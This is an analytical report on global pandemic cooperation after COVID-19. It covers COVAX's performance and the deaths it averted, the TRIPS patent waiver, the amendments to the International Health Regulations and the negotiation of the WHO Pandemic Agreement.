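In 2022 the shortage turned into a surplus. Full vaccination in the 92 subsidised countries rose from 28 per cent of the population in January to 52 per cent in November, and COVAX began to renegotiate contracts for doses it no longer needed. Subsidised countries had indicated that they would want nearly 550 million doses in 2023, but their final requests came to only 120 million (Gavi, 2023). By October 2023, nearly two years late, COVAX had almost reached its original target, having delivered 1.97 billion doses, 1.76 billion of them to subsidised countries (Gavi, 2023).

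When COVAX closed, 57 per cent of people in the 92 countries had received a full initial course, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. COVAX had supplied 74 per cent of all doses that reached low-income countries. But in 2021 it supplied only 1.3 per cent of the doses that reached its self-financing high-income members, so the plan for a common purchaser for rich and poor countries had largely failed.

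### Deaths averted and deaths that more vaccine could have prevented

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths vaccines prevented between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They fitted a model of transmission to death figures from 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then ran it again without vaccines. Their estimate was 14.4 million using officially reported COVID-19 deaths and 19.8 million using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the period. The second estimate covers poor countries better because many register only a fraction of deaths, but it relies on modelled figures where governments published none.

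Both estimates assume that transmission would have followed the same trend without vaccines. Governments would probably have kept restrictions for longer, and people would have been more cautious, so the true number of deaths averted may well be lower. The researchers also had to assume that people of the same age faced the same risk of dying from infection in every country.

The model also estimates how many more deaths would have been averted if vaccination targets had been met. COVAX aimed to cover 20 per cent of people in each subsidised country by the end of 2021, and 41 of the countries in the model fell short. Reaching that target would have averted about 156,900 more deaths, 81,750 of them in low-income countries. Reaching WHO's target of 40 per cent in every country would have averted about 599,300 more deaths, 200,000 of them in low-income countries.

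Watson and colleagues report that meeting the COVAX target would have averted "an additional 45%" of deaths in low-income countries. This means 45 per cent more than the roughly 180,000 deaths that vaccines did avert there, not 45 per cent of all deaths. Low-income countries had about 1.09 million excess deaths from the start of the pandemic to December 2021, and the 81,750 avoidable deaths amount to about 7.5 per cent of that total.

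The calculation probably understates the harm caused by delay. To model a country that met its target, the researchers multiplied its actual roll-out by a constant factor, so doses that actually arrived late also arrive late in the model. The model therefore estimates the effect of more doses, not earlier ones. However, it may overstate the benefit of more supply, because it assumes that health services could have given every extra dose, and some lacked staff, refrigeration or public demand.

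*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models the effect of timing in 20 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. If they had vaccinated people at the daily rates of selected rich countries, they could have avoided between 54 and 94 per cent of their deaths in the period it covers. If they had received the same number of doses as they actually did, but as early as rich countries, they could have avoided between 6 and 50 per cent. The wide ranges reflect large differences between countries, and a sample of 20 cannot represent all poorer countries. Still, the second scenario suggests that early delivery matters even where the final number of doses is adequate.

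Gavi estimates that COVAX doses averted 2.7 million deaths in the subsidised countries by the end of 2022. Another Gavi paper cites an estimate that vaccines from all sources averted 13.3 million deaths there in the same period, which would make COVAX's share about a fifth. Health Policy Watch reports that COVAX accounted for three-quarters of the deaths averted in low-income countries, almost the same as its share of the doses there. The estimate therefore seems to credit COVAX roughly in proportion to the doses it delivered. If so, it counts those doses as vaccine that countries would otherwise have lacked. Some countries would have bought or received doses elsewhere, though the poorest would have found that hardest. Gavi has an interest in a high figure, and it helped to fund the work of Watson and colleagues, who state that their sponsors had no role in it.

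### Was COVAX a success?

The case for COVAX is that within a few months health organisations created a purchasing scheme that included nearly every country, raised more than $12 billion for its poorer members and generally paid the lowest prices on the market. Nothing comparable existed in earlier pandemics. This supports the claim that a crisis can speed up institution-building, provided that organisations with staff, donors and experience of buying vaccines already exist. Gavi and UNICEF had used advance purchases before, although never on this scale.

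Critics judge COVAX by its purpose, which was to share vaccines fairly while they were scarce, and by that measure it failed. Cooper and colleagues attribute the shortfall of 2021 mainly to COVAX's inability to secure supply, and describe this partly as a failure of international solidarity. They think the designers underestimated how far countries would put their own populations first. RTI International, assessing the whole period to 2023, considers the scale of deliveries a major achievement but concludes that COVAX did not fully meet its goal of equitable access.

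Both verdicts are right, because they concern different kinds of contribution. Rich governments gave COVAX a great deal of money, and later gave it doses they didn't need, but they did not give up their own priority for early doses. The money was a real sacrifice by the test of cooperation also applied to the ceasefire and debt deals, but it could not buy vaccine that other buyers had already reserved.

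The main reply from COVAX's designers is that they had to work within existing political and financial conditions. In a white paper on the lessons of COVAX, Gavi (2022) concludes that people planning for the next pandemic should expect hoarding, export restrictions and nationalism. It closes by describing COVAX as an emergency solution that its partners had to build and fund during the pandemic, without reserves. On this view, the remedy is to have money and factories ready in advance. Gavi has since planned a First Response Fund to pay for vaccines at the start of a pandemic, and an accelerator that offers up to $1 billion to manufacturers in Africa.

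A small group in and around Gavi made most of the early decisions, with donor governments well represented and poorer countries hardly involved. Staff told the evaluators that wider consultation would have taken time they didn't have. That is plausible for April 2020, when people at Gavi expected the pandemic to last about a year. But the group's members shared the same optimistic assumptions, and officials from countries that depended on one supplier might have questioned them.

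The reply about nationalism is a strong account of what Gavi could control but a weaker defence of the original plan, because the largest buyers had said before the design was complete that they would stay outside. A scheme for the poorest countries alone might have been easier to manage, and Cooper and colleagues now recommend something close to that, focused mainly on the countries least able to buy for themselves. But such a scheme would still have competed with rich buyers for the same doses, and other governments would have had to promise it a share of supply before a shortage, as negotiators have tried to arrange in the Pandemic Agreement.

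### What India and South Africa asked for

On 2 October 2020, 246 days after WHO's declaration, India and South Africa asked the WTO to waive parts of its agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. The agreement requires members to protect patents for at least 20 years from the filing date. It also covers trade secrets, which include much of the practical knowledge a factory needs to make a vaccine. Under the proposed waiver, a government could have let local companies copy COVID-19 products without facing a complaint at the WTO.

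The two countries argued that a handful of companies could not supply the world, and that people would die from shortages as long as those companies decided who could produce. More than 60 WTO members eventually co-sponsored the proposal. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Japan resisted it, as did the United States at first. In practice, the WTO makes such decisions by consensus, so a few determined members could hold up the proposal.

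Opponents of the waiver made three main arguments. They said that patents reward the investment that had produced the vaccines, and that weakening them would discourage companies from responding to the next pandemic. They also said that shortages of ingredients, equipment and trained staff were limiting supply, rather than patents. Finally, they pointed out that TRIPS already allows compulsory licences, which let a company make a patented product without the patent owner's consent, in return for paying the owner.

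Compulsory licences were hard to use in practice, which weakened the argument about them. A government has to issue them under its own law, product by product, and a vaccine may involve many patents. TRIPS also normally requires production under such a licence to serve mainly the home market, which is little help to a country without a vaccine factory. Since 2003 a special procedure has allowed exports to such countries, but it had been used successfully only once, to supply HIV medicine from Canada to Rwanda. In 2021 Bolivia tried to use the procedure to import 15 million doses from a Canadian company, Biolyse, but the company never got the licence it needed from Canada.

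The argument about manufacturing capacity is stronger. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no competitor quickly produced a copy, because Moderna did not share its know-how. Scientists at a WHO-backed centre in South Africa started work on their own version in 2021 and had made only laboratory quantities by early 2022. The Serum Institute, by contrast, signed an agreement with AstraZeneca in June 2020, received the technology and was supplying vaccine by January 2021. Manufacturers could thus supply vaccine far sooner with the developer's permission and know-how than with only a promise not to enforce patents.

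This comparison doesn't fully answer the proposal's supporters, who had asked for a waiver of trade secrets as well as patents. But a waiver would only have let governments stop protecting those secrets, and Moderna could still have refused to train anyone. COVAX did little to fill this gap, since it did not focus on technology transfer and Gavi took an active part only in the arrangement with the Serum Institute.

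### The decision of June 2022

On 5 May 2021, when India's wave of infections was near its worst, the United States changed its position and announced that it would support a waiver for vaccines. The European Union still opposed a waiver and proposed clearer rules on compulsory licences instead. The United States, the European Union, India and South Africa spent much of the following year looking for a compromise, and ministers adopted a decision in Geneva on 17 June 2022.

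| | Proposal of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products | Everything needed to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 | Vaccines, with their ingredients and production processes |
| Rights | Patents, trade secrets, industrial designs and copyright | Patents, with a clarification on clinical trial data held by regulators |
| Who could use it | All WTO members | Developing countries, though those able to make vaccines already were encouraged to opt out |
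| Duration | Until most of the world's population had developed immunity | Five years, with a possible extension |

The decision mostly simplified compulsory licensing. An eligible government could authorise production by emergency order without negotiating with the patent owner, and the manufacturer could export any share of its output to other eligible countries. This removed the export restriction that had made ordinary compulsory licences unhelpful. The decision did not suspend patents generally or require any government or company to share technology.

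Before the decision, Welsh wrote that rich countries' defence of vaccine makers' rights frustrated the goals of many poorer countries. The final text supports her view, since the side that resisted the waiver got most of what it wanted. The waiver's supporters obtained one useful change in the law, 623 days after they had asked for a much larger one.

By then the change could have little effect, because COVAX had more vaccine than its members could use and a company that started to build a production line in June 2022 would have entered a shrinking market. No government is known to have used the decision. An earlier and broader waiver might have been used, because the incentive to make more vaccine was far stronger in late 2020. But the experience with Moderna's patents suggests that new producers without help would have needed more than a year, so even a prompt waiver might have added little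 supply during the worst shortage.

Ministers had also given themselves six months to agree on whether to extend the decision to tests and treatments. An extension could still have helped, since new antiviral drugs were expensive and hard to obtain in many poorer countries. Members missed the December 2022 deadline and had still not agreed in early 2024.

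## Amending the International Health Regulations, 2022 to 2025

After COVID-19, WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) twice, getting further than the WTO's members did with patents. The larger set of amendments has bound most countries since 19 September 2025. States had rewritten the regulations once before, after the SARS outbreak, so the two efforts can be compared.

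### The revision that SARS revived

The IHR grew out of the International Sanitary Regulations, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 1951. By the 1990s, the IHR required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The Assembly called for a revision in 1995, but few governments pressed for one, and WHO's staff spent the next years on technical groundwork. They tested having countries report syndromes, such as acute haemorrhagic fever, instead of named diseases, but dropped the idea after a pilot study.

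SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002. It was not one of the three listed diseases, so the IHR did not require China to report it, and the Chinese authorities disclosed little for months. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, relying partly on unofficial reports that the regulations gave it no clear authority to use. Eleven weeks later the Assembly set up a working group, open to all members, to finish the revision. The Assembly adopted the new regulations just under two years later, on 23 May 2005, and they entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to the Bahrain Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*.

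The 2005 regulations cover almost any serious health risk that might cross borders, whatever its cause. They let WHO act on unofficial reports and created the category of "public health emergency of international concern". SARS had shown why these changes mattered, but WHO's staff had concluded before 2003 that a list of diseases was too narrow.

The SARS case suggests that a crisis helps most when officials have already done the slow work. The outbreak was over by July 2003, with fewer than 800 deaths, so governments did nearly all their bargaining after the danger had passed. Fear of SARS can't have been the only thing that kept them negotiating. H5N1, a dangerous strain of bird flu, was spreading in Asia at the time and probably helped to hold their attention.

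### The American proposals and the shorter waiting period

After the 2005 revision, states amended the regulations only once before COVID-19, in 2014, to change the rules on yellow fever certificates. After the West African Ebola epidemic, a WHO review committee advised against amending the regulations and urged governments to carry out the existing rules. Without the pandemic, states would therefore have been unlikely to begin a large revision in 2022.

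The United States set the process in motion, as Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*, recounts. The proposals it submitted in January 2022 would have:

- set tight deadlines for governments to answer WHO's enquiries about a suspected outbreak
- allowed WHO to issue an alert short of a full emergency
- created a committee to monitor compliance

That month, WHO's Executive Board urged members to consider amendments. African governments objected to handling the American proposals ahead of other countries', and in May the Assembly adopted only a small part of the American proposals.

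The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) records that the World Health Assembly made procedural amendments to Articles 55, 59, 61, 62 and 63 on 28 May 2022. They mainly halved the wait before future amendments take effect, from 24 months after WHO notifies governments to 12. Governments would also have 10 months to reject an amendment instead of 18.

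The old waiting period still applied to the 2022 amendments, which took effect on 31 May 2024, the day before the Assembly adopted the main package. Under the old rule, the main package would have taken effect in September 2026, so the shorter waiting period saved exactly a year.

### From 300 proposals to a final text

At the same Assembly in May 2022, states opened negotiations on the main package. This mandate came about 28 months after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency. Sixteen states submitted proposals by the 30 September deadline, four of them on behalf of regional groups, including the EU and WHO's African region. The European Commission counted more than 300 proposed amendments. They would have changed 33 of the 66 articles and five of the nine annexes, and added six articles and two annexes.

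A working group negotiated the amendments from 14 November 2022 to 24 May 2024, according to the European Commission. The World Health Assembly adopted them on 1 June 2024. At the same meeting, it extended the parallel talks on a pandemic treaty by up to a year, according to Devex's *Countries agree to amend global health security rules*.

| | 2005 revision | 2022 amendments | 2024 amendments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
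| Work begins | 1995, with a new working group in May 2003 | January 2022 | May 2022 |
| Adoption | 23 May 2005 | 28 May 2022 | 1 June 2024 |
| WHO notifies governments | 15 June 2005 | 31 May 2022 | 19 September 2024 |
| Entry into force | 15 June 2007 | 31 May 2024 | 19 September 2025 |
| Days from adoption to entry into force | 753 | 734 | 475 |

The 2003 working group and the 2022 mandate each led to an adopted text in about two years, well after the emergency had ended (WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023). The two efforts differed more in how long they took to start. States set up the 2003 group eleven weeks after the SARS alert, because a revision was already under way, but took more than two years after the COVID-19 declaration to agree on the 2022 mandate. In that time they fought the pandemic, waited for reviews of what had gone wrong and argued about whether to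 write a new treaty.

Some critics object that the last stage was too fast. Article 55 requires WHO to send governments the text of a proposed amendment at least four months before the Assembly that considers it, and negotiators were still changing the text in the final week. WHO answers that it circulated all the original proposals in November 2022. This reading of Article 55 is reasonable, since delegates could hardly negotiate if every new compromise restarted the four-month period. But the late changes left national parliaments and the public very little time to study the final wording before the vote.

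### What the amendments changed

The best-known change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The European Commission's *ANNEX to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024) reproduces the amended text. A pandemic emergency is a public health emergency of international concern that results from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
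- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

All four conditions must hold, but a high risk is enough for the first three, so WHO does not have to wait for hospitals to fill up. The new level clears up a confusion from March 2020, when WHO used the word "pandemic" although it had no legal meaning. A declaration adds few duties beyond those of an ordinary emergency. It matters more for the Pandemic Agreement, because some of the agreement's provisions on sharing vaccines depend on a declaration.

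Each state must also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation of the regulations across its government. The 2005 text required only a focal point, an office that exchanges information with WHO. A ministry of health often can't instruct the ministries that oversee airports or farms, so an authority with a wider remit might help. However, each state decides how much power to give it.

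The new Coordinating Financial Mechanism was set up to analyse what countries need, find gaps in funding and help match countries with donors. It holds no money for countries to draw on. The World Health Assembly resolution that adopted the amendments allows later agreements on pandemics to use the mechanism. WHO must now also work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products during an emergency, and publish assessments of whether these products are available and affordable.

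Finally, the amendments create a committee of all states party to the regulations, which is to meet at least once every two years. It replaced the compliance committee the United States proposed and has much less power. It can discuss problems and encourage cooperation, but the text rules out any punitive role.

Negotiators dropped or weakened most of the other ambitious proposals too:

- The lower-level alert disappeared.
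- So did the fixed deadlines for governments to accept WHO's offers of help in investigating an outbreak.
- Some states had wanted to remove the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations, but it stayed.
- African governments had sought firm duties to share technology and limit intellectual property rights in an emergency. The final text asks states to support access only as far as their laws and resources allow.
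- The main dispute over who shares pathogens, and what they get in return, went to the treaty talks.

If these amendments had been in force in January 2020, WHO might have warned governments earlier and more clearly. But it could not have compelled China to admit investigators or stopped other governments from closing their borders and hoarding masks.

### How the opt-out rule worked

Governments that do not respond by the deadline are taken to accept the amendments, and the time they have to respond starts when WHO notifies them. In its resolution, the Assembly told the Director-General to notify governments promptly. This had taken three days in 2022, but it took 110 in 2024. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, WHO sent the notice on 19 September 2024, and governments had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or enter reservations against particular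 ones. The amendments took effect two months after that deadline. If WHO had notified governments as quickly as in 2022, the amendments would have taken effect in early June 2025.

The old periods still applied to Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected the 2022 amendments. Their deadline to object to the main package was in March 2026, and it was due to take effect for them that September.

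The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. It had already begun to withdraw from WHO, but without the rejection, the amendments would still have bound it. HHS (2025), the US health department, claimed that the amendments would give WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures" it saw fit. The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* quotes a joint statement by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They also feared "unwarranted interference" with the country's right to make its own health policy, and they would not accept international policies that infringed Americans' speech, privacy or personal liberties.

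The claim about lockdowns is wrong. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* explains that WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding. The American objection fits some of the 2022 proposals much better than the adopted text. The worries about speech and privacy have slightly more basis, because states must develop the capacity to address misinformation under the amended regulations, which also provide for digital health certificates. Still, each government decides how to deal with misinformation, and the German ministry describes digital certificates as a possibility.

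Italy's health minister sent WHO a letter of rejection on the same day, according to 9colonne, an Italian news agency. This went against the European Commission's November 2024 proposal that EU members accept the amendments in the Union's interest. The regulations have 196 states parties (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025), and the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental policy institute of developing countries, reports that only a few besides the United States rejected the amendments.

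A government that supports the amendments can still reject them or enter a reservation as a precaution if its parliament hasn't approved them by the deadline, then withdraw the rejection or reservation once parliament agrees. Germany's constitution requires a law before the country can accept such changes. The cabinet approved the bill on 16 July 2025, three days before the deadline, with parliament still to consider it. The opt-out rule lets many governments accept amendments without a vote at home, but not where the national constitution requires one.

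States that reject the amendments stay under the earlier version, so two sets of rules now apply. Few states rejected them, but the American rejection matters because the United States had started the process and had wanted stricter duties than the ones it refused. Its government changed in January 2025, three years after the proposals of January 2022 and between the adoption of the amendments and the deadline for rejecting them. A faster negotiation would have put the decision before the administration that had asked for the amendments.

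### Use of the new provisions

Tedros first had to decide whether to apply the new level of alarm during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. On 17 May 2026, he declared an emergency of international concern but found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026). The statement includes detailed reasons for declaring the emergency but none for withholding the higher level. At the time, the Congolese province of Ituri had eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases, and Uganda had two confirmed cases.

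The emergency committee met two days later and agreed on both points, as WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records. In January 2020, Tedros had waited for the committee to meet twice before declaring an emergency. The amendments don't explain the faster declaration, because the 2005 text already let him declare one before the committee met if the affected countries agreed.

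The outbreak then grew much larger. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths. The next day, after the committee's third meeting, Tedros decided the event was still an emergency of international concern. Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but neither had new ones, so the disease had not spread widely within several states. The new level has let WHO raise an alarm without suggesting that another COVID-19 was under way. Otherwise, the decision of 17 May could have been the same under the old rules.

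The new committee of states took nearly a year to meet for the first time. It was due to consider draft terms of reference for itself, an expert subcommittee and the financing mechanism in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, object that the drafts would weaken governments' control:

- The committee's terms don't mention oversight of WHO's own work, including its duty to help countries get health products.
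- The committee's officers would choose the subcommittee's experts with help from WHO's staff, so other governments could only propose names for a roster.
- Governments would have no seats in the financing mechanism, and the draft doesn't explain who makes its decisions.

Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar want the IHR to do more for poorer countries, and the meeting could still change the drafts they were criticising. But the drafts show that a year after the financing mechanism was legally created, there was no agreement on how it would work. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar also write that WHO had not published the required assessment of medical products for the Ebola outbreak. There was less to assess than usual, because no vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola was approved when the emergency began, but health workers also needed tests and protective equipment.

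### Why this route was faster

The Assembly adopted the amendments 353 days before the Pandemic Agreement, although it had opened the treaty talks about six months before the talks on the amendments. The amendments have taken effect, but the treaty is not yet open for signature.

After adoption, the legal form accounts for most of the gap. The 475 days from adoption to entry into force consisted of the time WHO took to send the notice and a fixed one-year period. Controversy could not lengthen the wait, because a state that rejects the amendments exempts only itself. A treaty with the same content would have had to wait for ratifications.

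The legal form explains much less of the time before adoption. The 2005 revision and both sets of amendments went through the same legal procedure, but the Assembly adopted the procedural changes of 2022 about four months after the American proposals, took two years over the main package, and took ten years over the revision it had requested in 1995. The texts differed in how much they required of governments and how much preparation had already been done. The modest content of the 2024 package, especially the decision to give up on enforcement, therefore probably mattered more than the legal form at this stage.

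But amending existing regulations also made modest changes easier to accept. When negotiators can't agree on an amendment to one article, the old article stays in force and they can still adopt the rest. In a new treaty, the same disagreement may leave no rule on the subject. The parallel treaty talks also helped, because negotiators could move the hardest dispute there. Travel Industry Today's *A GLOBAL STEP TOWARDS PANDEMIC PREPAREDNESS* quotes Lawrence Gostin, a health law expert at Georgetown University, as expecting the amendments to "simplify negotiations for the pandemic agreement". The amendments did supply a definition of a pandemic emergency. But they left treaty negotiators with the issue on which rich and poor countries disagreed most, so some of the time states saved on the regulations was lost to delays in the treaty.

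## Negotiating the WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2021 to 2025

Negotiators moved the dispute out of the IHR and into talks on a separate treaty. Charles Michel, then President of the European Council, had proposed that treaty at the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. He did so on 12 November 2020, 287 days after WHO declared the emergency. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement four and a half years after his proposal, but it is not yet binding.

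### From a speech to a mandate

Eccleston-Turner, Burci and Wenham (2026) write in *Trade-Offs in the International Legal Regime* that a joint statement by Tedros and 26 other leaders, published on 30 March 2021, cemented support for a treaty. The signatories included the heads of state or government of France, Germany, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, so the proposal was no longer only European. But the leaders of the United States, China and Russia did not sign, and the signatories had not agreed on what a treaty should contain.

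The Independent Panel was more specific when it reported in May 2021. It wanted binding commitments, independent oversight and sustainable financing, according to *The pandemic agreement* (Correia, 2025).

The Assembly's special session on the treaty opened on 29 November 2021, three days after WHO named Omicron a variant of concern. Precious Matsoso, a South African official who later co-chaired the talks, recalled masks, social distancing and tight limits on in-person meetings. On 1 December, 671 days after the declaration, the Assembly set up an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body and gave it until May 2024. The EU wanted a binding treaty and the United States was reluctant to promise one in advance, so the mandate called for "a convention, agreement or other international instrument". This wording let states start talks before they had settled the legal form.

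The pandemic had persuaded both richer and poorer countries to negotiate, but they had drawn different lessons from it and had not agreed on the treaty's purpose. Richer countries mainly wanted to detect and stop outbreaks earlier, especially of diseases that pass from animals to people (Eccleston-Turner et al.). Poorer countries, after the vaccine shortages of 2021, wanted binding guarantees of vaccines and medicines.

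### The first draft and the final text

The negotiating body first met in February 2022. In July it chose to pursue a treaty under Article 19 of WHO's Constitution, while leaving open the use of regulations for some parts. Its officers then wrote a "zero draft", which WHO circulated on 1 February 2023, fourteen months after the mandate. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency three months later, so governments did nearly all their bargaining over the wording after the emergency had ended.

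The table compares parts of the zero draft with the text that the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, as WHO (2025) published it.

| Subject | Zero draft, February 2023 | Adopted text, May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending at home | At least 5 per cent of current health spending each year for pandemics and the recovery of health systems | Maintain or increase funding "as necessary", subject to available resources |
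| Help for other countries | A percentage of GDP, with the figure left blank | Work to mobilise additional money |
| Intellectual property in a pandemic | Support temporary waivers | Cooperate "as appropriate" on temporary measures agreed in other organisations |
| Products for WHO to distribute in a pandemic | 20 per cent of production, half of it donated | A target of 20 per cent of participating companies' production, with at least 10 per cent donated |
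| Compliance | Procedures to promote compliance and address non-compliance | A non-punitive mechanism that makes non-binding recommendations |
| Reservations by individual states | Forbidden unless the text expressly allows them | Allowed unless they conflict with the agreement's purpose |

This comparison makes the retreat look larger than it was, because the officers wrote the zero draft as a starting point and no government had accepted it. Still, most of its precise obligations disappeared or became optional.

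The provision reserving a share of production for WHO was weakened least. It covers vaccines, treatments and tests, but no longer protective equipment. It will apply only to companies that sign contracts with WHO, and negotiators left the definition of a participating company to the unfinished annex.

### Financing

Poorer governments argued that they could not take on new duties without new money, and many wanted a dedicated fund controlled by the treaty's members. Donor governments preferred existing channels, such as the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022. They also did not want a treaty to set part of their budgets.

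The 5 per cent floor would not have settled this argument. For illustration, a country that spends $40 per person on health each year would have had to set aside $2, while one that spends $6,000 would have had to set aside $300. A floor on domestic spending therefore raises the least money where laboratories and clinics are weakest. The promised share of GDP could have helped, but governments never agreed on a figure.

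Negotiators dropped the minimum for domestic funding well before the talks ended. Under the revised draft that WHO (2024) issued in March 2024, governments would be asked only to maintain or increase this funding "as necessary". The final text creates no fund. The treaty will share the IHR's Coordinating Financial Mechanism, and no government has to pay into it.

### Technology transfer

The arguments over technology transfer were much the same as those over the patent waiver. Poorer countries wanted governments to promise to help factories in other countries, while countries with large pharmaceutical industries wanted companies to decide whether to share their know-how. *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support* (Cullinan, 2025) reports that Switzerland supported "a pragmatic, voluntary approach within existing frameworks".

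The experience with Moderna's patents suggests that technology transfer works only if the developer cooperates. But governments fund much of the research, and they can attach conditions to that money before a company has anything to protect.

The negotiators settled on the phrase "as mutually agreed" and defined it in a footnote as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". Poorer countries had resisted the word "voluntary" because they feared opponents would use it against compulsory licences. The footnote therefore adds that the definition does not affect rights under other international agreements, which include the right to issue such licences under WTO rules. Both sides thus kept their existing legal positions. One participant in a later discussion of the talks said that the agreement's provisions on technology transfer lacked ambition, according to Health Policy Watch's *Mistrust,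 Trump and Multilateralism*.

The agreement kept the idea of attaching conditions to public research money. Under Article 9, each country must develop a policy on including terms in its research grants and contracts to promote timely and fair access to the resulting products. The policy may cover licences for manufacturers in developing countries, affordable prices and the sharing of technology. Each government chooses the terms, so a weak policy would satisfy the article. Each country must also have a policy on publishing the terms.

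### Surveillance duties

The EU wanted detailed duties to look for dangerous diseases in people, animals and the environment, an approach known as One Health. Most governments agreed at the outset that preventing outbreaks was important. Poorer countries then objected to the proposed duties for several reasons, which Eccleston-Turner and colleagues set out:

- Surveillance on this scale is expensive, and the EU's proposals came without strong guarantees of money or technical help.
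- Strict standards for animal health and food safety could become barriers to their agricultural exports.
- Rules on wildlife could penalise Indigenous and local communities that eat it.
- Poorer countries would carry demanding obligations largely to protect richer ones.

More than 60 non-governmental organisations made similar objections in an open letter. The last objection is less convincing than the others, because an outbreak usually harms its country of origin first. But the complaint about money is sound, because if early detection in one country protects everyone, that country will spend less on it than would be best for the world unless others share the cost.

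The EU also had good reason for its position. The IHR mostly apply once people are ill, and by then a disease that spreads easily may be hard to contain. A treaty about vaccines alone would not have addressed prevention.

Negotiators could not settle surveillance separately from vaccines, because poorer countries withheld agreement on prevention to obtain better terms on sharing pathogens and the benefits from using them. When it became clear that pathogen sharing would need an annex, the EU insisted on one for prevention too. Eccleston-Turner and colleagues think the prevention annex was probably unnecessary in practice. Other organisations complicated the dispute, particularly the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which disliked WHO leading talks on animal health.

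Governments accepted a much weaker version of the prevention articles at the end of the negotiations. Each country must have plans or programmes covering ten subjects, among them diseases that pass from animals to people, laboratory safety and drug-resistant infections. The duty is "subject to the availability of resources", and each country takes its own circumstances into account. The final text drops the zero draft's joint exercises every two years and universal peer review of countries' readiness. Countries will monitor and periodically assess themselves, with WHO's help if they need it.

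### National sovereignty

Supporters of President Trump called the treaty a "power grab" by WHO. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, who has spoken out against COVID-19 vaccines, said it violated member states' sovereignty and interfered disproportionately with human rights, according to The Irish Times' *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (2025).

Under the zero draft, WHO's Director-General would have declared pandemics but could not have ordered governments to respond in a particular way. Negotiators replaced this provision with the new "pandemic emergency" category in the amended International Health Regulations. They also answered the critics in Article 22, which states that nothing in the agreement gives WHO authority to change or prescribe a country's laws or policies, or to require specific actions such as lockdowns, vaccine mandates or bans on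 travellers.

A government can reasonably refuse a treaty on grounds of sovereignty, because every treaty limits what its members may do. But the claim that WHO would control national health measures is false. Article 22 removed no power that WHO already had, so the treaty's supporters gave up little by agreeing to it.

Poorer countries also relied on sovereignty, but for the opposite purpose. Under the final text, as under international law generally, states have sovereign rights over their biological resources, including pathogens. Those rights gave countries where new diseases emerge something to trade for vaccines, but negotiators from richer countries worried that the rights would slow the sharing of samples in an emergency.

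### The missed deadline and the American withdrawal

The negotiators stopped work on 24 May 2024 without an agreed text. They still disagreed about prevention, technology transfer and the exchange of pathogens for vaccines. On 1 June the Assembly gave them until May 2025 and allowed for an earlier special session if they finished in 2024, but they did not. In July Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, replaced the Dutch official Roland Driece as Matsoso's co-chair.

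On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. He had first given notice of withdrawal in July 2020, but President Joe Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before it took effect. The second notice, dated 22 January 2025, required twelve months to take effect, and the American government declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026. Firstpost's *A victory for public health* describes the United States as by far WHO's largest financial backer and notes that it had spent billions of dollars developing COVID-19 vaccines.

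The other governments reached consensus 86 days after Trump's order. They did so at 01:57 on 16 April, according to the document WHO (2025) later presented to the Assembly. Matsoso counted 13 formal rounds of negotiation, many of them extended, while Third World Resurgence (2025) reports 20 sessions.

Trump's withdrawal may have helped the other countries finish the agreement. People's Health Movement's *World Health Assembly 78* reports that many delegations supported it in the spirit of protecting multilateralism. Negotiators already had a deadline in May, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the withdrawal helped. But if it did, a political shock in 2025 gave governments some of the urgency that the pandemic had given them in 2021, and the agreement cannot be attributed to COVID-19 alone.

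### The vote of May 2025

The agreement went to a committee of the World Health Assembly on 19 May, where 173 members asked to speak. The organisers had hoped for approval by consensus, but Slovakia insisted on a vote. The committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Approval needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so 83 votes would have been enough. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

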